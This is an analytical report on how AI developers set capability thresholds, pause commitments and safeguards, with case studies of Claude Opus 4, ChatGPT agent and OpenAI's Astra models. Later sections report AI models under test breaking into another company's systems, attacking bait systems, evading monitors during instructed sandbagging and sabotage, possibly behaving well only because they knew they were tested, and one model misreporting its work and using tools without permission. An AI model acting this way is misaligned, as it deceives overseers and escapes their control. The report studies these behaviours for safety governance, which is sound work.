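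A model crosses the third threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks this will first apply to models used inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors. It plans to describe the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in published Risk Reports. Crossing this threshold therefore obliges the company to disclose and explain, but the table adds no requirement to stop.

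The fourth threshold is for automated research. There is no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, or for cyberattack, the area of OpenAI's first Critical designation.

The recommendations call for developers to make a "strong argument" about risk. For the first threshold, for example, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic used to define future safety levels by lists of required controls, but found the lists too rigid. A developer can adapt an argument to a new kind of attack or a better safeguard, whereas it could complete an outdated list and still be unsafe. However, arguments are harder to check than lists, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment.

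Anthropic's policy replaces an automatic stop with a recurring decision about whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, which the company must explain in a public Risk Report every three to six months. If it finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The policy requires delays to development or deployment only under conditions that depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic (2026) clarified in its notes on version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but the policy does not require it to.

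### When does AI research count as automated?

Anthropic has defined its threshold for automated research in more detail than the other leading developers, and has revised the definition twice since February 2026. One of the two ways a company can reach the threshold is by having models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers for up to five times what those employees cost.

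The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. This requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

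"Double the rate" means that one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years. Anthropic illustrates this in a footnote. Suppose that in an ordinary year the computing power available for training triples, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. Together they produce a ninefold gain:

3 × 3 = 9

A second ordinary year multiplies that result by nine again:

9 × 9 = 81

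Doubling the rate therefore fits two years' progress into one, turning a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. Doubling the gain itself would give only 18-fold.

The requirement is stricter than it sounds if automation speeds up research but not the supply of chips. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must account for the rest:

81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3

Algorithms would have to improve as much in one year as they ordinarily do in three. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not achieve that. Anthropic warns that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. The February version of its policy could be read as referring to either productivity or overall progress, and version 3.1 specified overall progress.

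Version 3.4 also made clear that AI does not cross the threshold by only keeping progress from slowing. For example, progress might have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools but stayed at ninefold with them. That is twice the rate without them, since a ninefold gain equals two years of threefold gains, but the overall rate has not changed. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of AI systems rapidly improving their successors. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research and remain below the threshold, unless its models could also replace the whole research staff.

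The word "expect" has the opposite effect, because it allows the company to act before the acceleration arrives. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the earlier conclusion concerns a single model. Evaluators may draw the line earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an "early warning threshold" by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from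 them was low.

Crossing the threshold requires Anthropic to do a good deal of work, but not to stop. The company must complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems. It must test its models systematically for harmful tendencies. Its own testers must become better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its public bounty programmes combined. It must publish the results in Risk Reports, which at least one independent outside expert or organisation must review.

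OpenAI has a much higher threshold than Anthropic and a harsher response. It would halt development until it had specified a standard, whereas Anthropic would respond with safeguards and reports. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is a step as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, completed in four weeks. The two companies measure progress differently, but Anthropic's illustrative baseline allows a rough comparison. Over three months, ordinary progress would multiply effective computing power by about 1.7, double speed by 3, and fivefold speed by about 16.

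### Google DeepMind and the other developers

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reached the weapons level if it gave people with low or medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". AI research had two levels. A model reached the first when its use had substantially sped up AI progress compared with the past, and the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

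The company recommended a degree of security on RAND's scale for each of these levels, from 2 for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation to 4 for fully automated research. Before general release of a model that had reached a level, its developers also had to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable, and an internal governance body had to find it adequate. Release therefore had to wait for approval, but the company set no such clear stop on development.

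In Meta's framework of February 2025, the "Stop development" level applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", a dangerous model might not qualify if people could already do the same thing by other means. If a model gave significant help without enabling the whole scenario, Meta would keep it internal until the company had reduced the risk.

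Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) rated weapons, cyberattack and advanced autonomy risks from low to critical. A high or critical rating led to further review and more safeguards before deployment. If Microsoft could not sufficiently mitigate a risk, it would pause development and deployment until its methods had improved. This stop covered more activities than most, but it began only after Microsoft had decided that its safeguards could not be made sufficient.

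Amazon's thresholds, also from 2025, covered weapons, cyberattack and automated research. A model crossed the automated research threshold if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that would pose severe risks. Amazon's rules barred deployment of a model that crossed a threshold unless its safeguards were "appropriate".

xAI relied more on numbers. Besides its limit of one restricted question in twenty, it required a model to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models state what they believe when under pressure to lie. Anyone with the same test and settings could check the result, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. The example shows why precision alone doesn't make a threshold protective.

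In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops its own models, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 that used two limits to define three zones. A model below the "yellow line" was in the green zone and suitable for routine deployment with monitoring. Between the yellow and red lines, developers had to strengthen safeguards and control deployment. Beyond the "red line", they had to suspend development, deployment or both. The requirement to suspend was clear, but when it applied depended on where experts drew the red line for each danger. The framework was guidance for developers generally and did not show that other Chinese companies had accepted the same limits.

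### The words that decide

The table sets out each response and the term that does most to determine whether an activity stops.

| Rule | Response at the threshold | What must stop | Deciding term |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Safeguards before deployment | Release, until safeguards are ready | "Sufficiently minimize" |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Safeguards during development | Development, until OpenAI specifies a standard | "Specified", then "sufficiently minimize" |
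| OpenAI, legal framework (2026) | More safeguards if residual risk is too high | Deployment | "Acceptable" |
| Anthropic 3.4 (2026) | Safeguards, monitoring and Risk Reports | Nothing, unless a condition about rivals applies | "Strong argument" |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Stronger security and a safety case | General release, until approval | "Adequate" |
| Meta (2025) | Restricted access and safeguards | Release, or development at the top level | "Uniquely enable" |
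| Microsoft (2025) | Review and safeguards | Development and deployment, if safeguards fail | "Sufficiently mitigate" |
| Amazon (2025) | Safeguards and a new test | Deployment, if safeguards fail | "Appropriate" |
| xAI (2025) | Compliance with numerical limits | Deployment | What counts as "restricted" |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) | Stronger safeguards, then suspension | Development, deployment or both | Position of the "red line" |

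Most of these terms describe the safeguards, which are the hardest part for outsiders to examine. Independent researchers can often test what a released model can do, but they usually can't inspect the company's security, its monitoring or its records of who has tried to misuse the model. A developer may therefore have to admit that its model has crossed a threshold, yet still decide almost entirely by itself whether anything stops.

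A company can reasonably leave its choice of safeguards open, since a fixed list would soon be out of date, and still specify the result they must achieve. For a model at its High threshold, for example, OpenAI could publish the minimum refusal rate, the set of attacks used to measure it and the longest time that monitors may take to detect misuse. OpenAI's framework already requires it to choose a measure and a passing level for each safeguard. If it published those levels before testing, outsiders could compare the test results with them and see whether the release should have stopped.

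## Can one company promise to stop if its rivals carry on?

A company can promise to stop even if its rivals carry on, but if the promise is voluntary, the company can withdraw it before it has to stop. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023, with narrow exceptions, and dropped it on 24 February 2026. It replaced the promise with public safety goals, regular risk reports and a few promises to delay that depend on its competitors.

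### The 2023 promise and its exceptions

Anthropic's first policy paired levels of model capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the policy's central promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company became able to build them before it could follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely blank, expecting to fill them in later. It hoped that governments would by then help with safeguards no company could build alone.

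Anthropic's promise to stop always had an exception. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. If it could not point to such a rival, it still had to wait.

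### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 kept Anthropic's existing safeguards but weakened its commitments for future levels of capability. For example, it turned a requirement for security against state hackers at a later level into a recommendation to the whole industry.

A new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, safeguards, policy and model behaviour. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments, and missing one does not oblige it to delay a model. By April it had met two of them, launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

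In the Risk Reports, which are also new, Anthropic must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if Anthropic's contribution to those risks looks small beside its rivals'.

The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A of the policy, which covers three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment until it can or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
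| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

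A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model that crossed only a weapons threshold would not trigger a delay under any of the scenarios, however far ahead the company was.

The "in the lead" scenario may never apply. Anthropic has told investors that it has met the research threshold, but it would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says those companies believe they could be near to automating AI research. The "strong safety measures" scenario requires every relevant competitor to be careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from the promise.

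Perhaps the most likely situation is that Anthropic is roughly level with several rivals, some careful and some not. Appendix A does not require a delay in that case, although Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

### Anthropic's argument and its premises

The company's case against an unconditional promise has four steps:

1. The danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do.
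2. If one of them pauses to add safeguards and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The one that paused falls behind and can no longer do useful safety research.
4. A promise to pause whatever others do could therefore leave the world less safe.

Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The first step is largely right about misuse, because a criminal can choose the least protected model. It is weaker for the risk that a model sabotages its developer's research or escapes the developer's control. A rival's unsafe model doesn't make Anthropic's any safer, so the risks from each company add up, and a pause by Anthropic would remove its own share.

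The middle steps depend on how much a pause would change what rivals do. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's models carry a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and its rivals' models together carry 3%, or about 4% in all. If Anthropic stops, its 1% disappears, so total risk rises only if the pause pushes the rivals' share above 4%, an increase of a third. That could happen if rivals hired Anthropic's staff and won its customers, or if they lost safety methods they would otherwise have copied. Total risk would not rise if rivals simply carried on as before. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of how much a pause would change the rivals' share.

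The length of the pause also matters. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026 and said this put it at a competitive disadvantage, but it remains among the leading developers. Anthropic worried about much longer pauses. It cites a RAND report that describes the highest grade of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible", so a company that promised to pause until it reached that grade could wait for years.

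A pause might also do good by warning others of danger. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal and might have prompted governments or other companies to act. Anthropic's experience suggests the evidence behind such a warning could be weak. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

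Even if every step of the argument holds, it supports only an exception for careless rivals, which the policy already had. Version 3.0 changed what happens when nobody knows what the rivals are doing. Previously, Anthropic had to wait unless it could show that a rival was careless. Now it may continue unless it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or clear evidence that they are far behind. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, so in most cases the new default will allow it to continue.

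### Was it a broken promise?

Critics object that Anthropic let people treat the promise as binding, benefited from their trust, and dropped it when it was close to mattering. thezvi collects the evidence for this. When a critic complained that the 2023 policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees described the policy as binding the company to a mast. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, argued that staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate.

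The timing strengthens the objection. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said this was getting harder to establish with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

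Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom thezvi quotes, says the company was discussing something like the rewrite internally in January 2025, so Anthropic did not improvise it in response to one model. Thomas also accepts that the company's statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and calls this poor judgement.

Few of the critics argue that Anthropic should have paused simply because it had said it would. thezvi argues that withdrawing the promise openly showed more integrity than quietly breaking it later would have, but that the company should still lose trust for it. On this view, readers should treat its remaining "commitments" as intentions, which seems fair for any that the company can revise by itself.

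The main reply is that the old promise was already distorting Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund compare three courses. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, but it would lose its position. It could keep the promise and use the exception, but it would be tempted to understate its own contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Their first reaction was negative, and they still worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the new disclosures.

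Candour is a gain, but it doesn't show that hard conditions fail. Anthropic itself says the old policy pushed it to build better filters against dangerous requests, because it needed them to meet the ASL-3 standard. The rule worked when the company could meet the target, but came under strain when the target might have been impossible. Anthropic could have kept hard conditions for safeguards it knew how to build. Williams and Freund suggest some easy additions, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's safety goals, or Board approval before any release above a set level of capability.

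Chris Painter of METR, whom thezvi also quotes, supported the new reports but feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could build gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

### When everyone's risk is marginal

Developers can all use marginal risk to excuse themselves at the same time. Suppose five companies each sell a model that could help a criminal group carry out the same attack, and the group needs only one of them. The chance of an attack this year is 10% with all five models on sale and 1% with none. If one company withdraws its model, the group uses another, and the chance stays at 10%. Each company can truthfully report that its own marginal risk is zero, although together they add nine percentage points.

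Anthropic's policy requires the company to justify this reasoning in its Risk Report. If the company finds that the risk from AI systems across the industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, the report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what the company has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

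The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. When marginal risk plays a major role, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses most of the company's directors, must also approve it. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

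These are better protections than a promise of restraint, because they put the argument on record and let people who did not write it reject it. However, Anthropic itself decides whether industry-wide risk is "high" and whether marginal risk played a "major role". It has found its own biological tests ambiguous, so it could honestly conclude for a long time that the risk is uncertain rather than high, and the extra approval would not be required. The yearly outside review of its compliance wouldn't necessarily catch this, because it covers procedure and not the substance of decisions.

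OpenAI's April 2025 framework also has a competitor clause, under which OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

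This is closer to Anthropic's old exception than to Appendix A, since OpenAI's normal requirements apply until it can show that a rival has behaved badly. The last condition sets a minimum that Anthropic's exception lacked, but the minimum falls with the rival's standards. If a careless company releases a model whose safeguards stop 50% of attacks, OpenAI could meet that condition with safeguards that stop 55%, even if it had previously required 95%. The only real limit is then the requirement not to increase overall risk. OpenAI judges its own compliance with that requirement, and could conclude that it had complied by using marginal reasoning like that of the five companies.

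### Proposals to slow down together

If one company's pause fails because its rivals carry on, the obvious remedy is for them all to pause together. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended version 3.0 by arguing that stopping would help nobody while competitors were "blazing ahead". In July 2026 he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow the leading developers deliberately. It asks the US government to support an international effort to create those means.

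By September the heads of both companies agreed that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down and would seek coordination with other developers. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* notes that an industry-wide agreement could face antitrust challenges. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so they may need a government's permission before agreeing to slow down.

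In November OpenAI became more specific. Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits with a shared measure called perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is 1 divided by the average probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, then:

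average = cube root of (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8) = cube root of 1/64 = 1/4

perplexity = 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. More capable models tend to have lower perplexity.

Developers already track perplexity in training, so it is a convenient common scale. To compare models fairly, though, every company would have to use the same unseen text and divide it into the same units. A model can also become much more dangerous through later training, better tools or more computing time without predicting text any better. Companies might therefore use perplexity to decide when a model needs scrutiny, but they can't use it to show that the model is safe.

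A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on the capabilities of superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people) relative to those of people. The limits would rise as people became more capable and confidence in safety grew. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. According to a summary of the proposal, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, and companies would use perplexity and other tests to tell when they had reached a limit. OpenAI did not specify the first limit or what evidence would pass the check, and until developers settle both, a company could endorse the proposal without changing what it does.

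### What would make a conditional promise checkable?

If a company's promise to stop depends on what its rivals do, outsiders must be able to tell whether the condition has been met. They can't if the condition is "strong evidence" that competitors are careful, because most of the evidence is inside other companies and the company making the promise decides what counts as strong.

Appendix A would have a further problem if every developer adopted it. Suppose several companies were equally advanced and each promised to contain catastrophic risk once all the others had done so. Nobody would have to go first, so they could all keep their promises without becoming any safer. The condition works better if it depends on rivals' promises instead of their safety, so that each company is bound as soon as the others have signed the same rule.

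For example, three companies might agree that none will train a model past a fixed score on an agreed set of tests until an outside auditor has approved its monitoring. A company that reaches the score must stop training within seven days. It may resume when the auditor approves its monitoring, or when the auditor finds that one of the other two, or a named company outside the agreement, has gone past the score without approval. If the auditor can't tell what the others have done, the stop continues for up to ninety days and then lapses.

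The figures are arbitrary, but each part answers a weakness in the existing promises. The auditor, rather than the company, judges what its rivals are doing. Naming those rivals prevents a company from using some distant and reckless competitor as an excuse. Continuing the stop under uncertainty restores the older default, and the ninety-day limit keeps a company from waiting years for evidence that never arrives. The auditor would need access to all the companies' training records, which is more than any of them now gives its competitors' reviewers. Leading developers agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, and those auditors could be a starting point if their contracts allowed it.

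The companies would also have to give up the freedom to rewrite the rule at short notice. Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect, so it could remove a stop condition just before meeting it. If changes that weaken the rule took effect only after six months, a company that expected to reach a threshold would usually still be bound by the rule when it did.

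## What has happened when a model reached a threshold?

In the cases known since May 2025, a company whose model reached a capability threshold added safeguards, sometimes delayed its work by a few weeks, and then released the model. OpenAI canceled one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because it performed badly on alignment tests, not because it had become too capable. Alignment tests measure whether a model behaves as people intend.

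### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not applied to any earlier model. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model had. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. In one Anthropic trial, people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet.

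Anthropic called the step precautionary and kept the option of removing the safeguards if later tests showed that the model didn't need them. When it released its previous model in February, it had warned that the next one might need ASL-3, so it had about three months to prepare.

No activity stopped, but Anthropic added filters that block dangerous exchanges about these weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives staff a better chance of noticing.

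Eight days before the release, however, a new version of Anthropic's policy had narrowed the security standard. The company no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders, meaning people with lasting access to the systems that handle them. Anthropic met the standard in force at release, which was easier to meet than the previous one.

### OpenAI's first High ratings

OpenAI reached its High threshold for biology and chemistry two months later, in much the same way. In June 2025 it described how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and work with outside experts as its models approached that level. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step research. The *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the document on tests and safeguards that OpenAI published with the model, reports that the company treated the launch as High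 and activated the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The same happened with cybersecurity. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model might reach the High threshold, according to *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025). It was training models to respond safely to harmful requests and setting up an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

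In all three cases, the company anticipated reaching the threshold and had its safeguards ready by launch. Safeguards against misuse by customers aren't needed until customers have access, so a company can build them while it finishes the model. OpenAI's Critical threshold is harder to prepare for because it also requires safeguards during development.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI acted within days of its first evidence about Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which the company published on 7 August, describes results from "the past few days". Those results and expert assessments had led OpenAI to conclude the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity.

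OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and encryption of the weights. It had monitored all training and testing that used tools since an earlier incident, in which its models under test had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. From 7 August it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Staff were expected to pause an activity if a monitor reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

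This pause had a clear restart condition, since each piece of work could resume once OpenAI had moved it into an environment that met the new requirements. Safety research had priority. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still paused, as was a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can mean that the answers were in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on the new version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol,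 and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that could run commands on a person's computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control.

These results are strong, but one of the two ways to reach Critical requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI described successes against a browser and an operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole, and any error would be on the side of caution.

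It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule, which halts development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In a single announcement, OpenAI published the designation, the standard that safeguards must meet and its judgement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, so the full halt never applied to a model it had officially placed at Critical. But OpenAI's practice is to treat a threshold as crossed when it can't rule this out, and by that practice the halt should have begun on 7 August. OpenAI could answer that the security controls it listed that day were the required standard. Its framework doesn't settle whether they were, and some work on Astra continued throughout August.

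### The safeguards at Astra's release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. Selected organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

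For everyone else, the company relied on several layers of protection. It trained Astra to refuse more attempts to get help with attacks, and to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered high-risk. Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then be asked to review the action. In software that customers have built on the model, the task ends.

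These protections also stop some harmless work. OpenAI warned that they might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It also acknowledged that the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from using Astra to repair their weaknesses, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. This is a real drawback because attackers may be using other companies' models against the same weaknesses.

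The evidence on Astra's own behaviour was mixed. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the test involved in the Hugging Face breach, and added nearby security systems as bait that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the bait in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra caused about half as many serious alarms as Sol.

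However, Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The monitors did not detect it when testers told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test, and Astra sometimes evaded them when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol overall.

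That defence relies more on Astra's good behaviour in tests, evidence that critics doubted. The news outlet Transformer objected that Astra was so aware of being tested that it might have been pretending to behave well. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the bait test related to the model's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The tests were reasonable evidence that the model would rarely act harmfully, but they left more doubt about whether the monitors would catch harmful actions quickly, as OpenAI's standard required.

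### The model OpenAI cancelled

After Astra, OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the new model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two respects: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

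OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for either fault. Its three areas concern what a model can do, and a model can be dishonest about its work at any level of ability. The bar Jain mentioned more likely came from the stricter alignment requirements OpenAI introduced in August, after the Hugging Face breach. Those included tests that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. OpenAI has not published a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether the same result would have blocked a release a year earlier.

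The cancellation applied to one model, and OpenAI kept developing models that were at least as capable. It chose to work on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable. On 26 October it published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the same series. The addendum covered deception of users and respect for warnings. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation.

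OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and High in AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI released Astra to the public seven weeks after withholding a model over its conduct. The two decisions are consistent if OpenAI had corrected the faults in the meantime, since its rules allow the release of a very capable model with adequate safeguards.

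### Restricted releases at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google also limited access to their strongest cyber capabilities in 2026, according to Futurum Group's industry analysis *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic offers the full cyber capability of its Mythos models only through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, while the related Fable 5.1 is more widely available. Google offers a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, but only to defenders it has vetted.

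At Anthropic, this restriction did not depend on a capability threshold, because the company's current policy has none for cyberattacks. Companies may therefore restrict dangerous models even when no rule requires it, because they have other reasons to, such as legal liability, their reputation, and the wish to give defenders a head start.

That makes it harder to credit thresholds with the safeguards that followed them. The best evidence that a threshold mattered comes from Astra, because OpenAI extended its monitoring and paused work as soon as it concluded that the model might be at Critical. Anthropic made no comparable pause that August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic maintained its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. But the two companies had different evidence about different models, so the contrast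 doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

### Crossings and outcomes

The table includes GPT-6.1 Astra for comparison, although it is not a case of a model reaching a capability threshold.

| Model | Finding | Time to decision | Stopped or added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic could not rule out its weapons threshold | About three months after a public warning | Filters and security added | Released with the safeguards |
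| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry | About a month after a public warning | Safeguards added | Released with the safeguards |
| OpenAI's first High cyber model (February 2026) | OpenAI treated it as High | About two months after a public warning | Safeguards added | Released |
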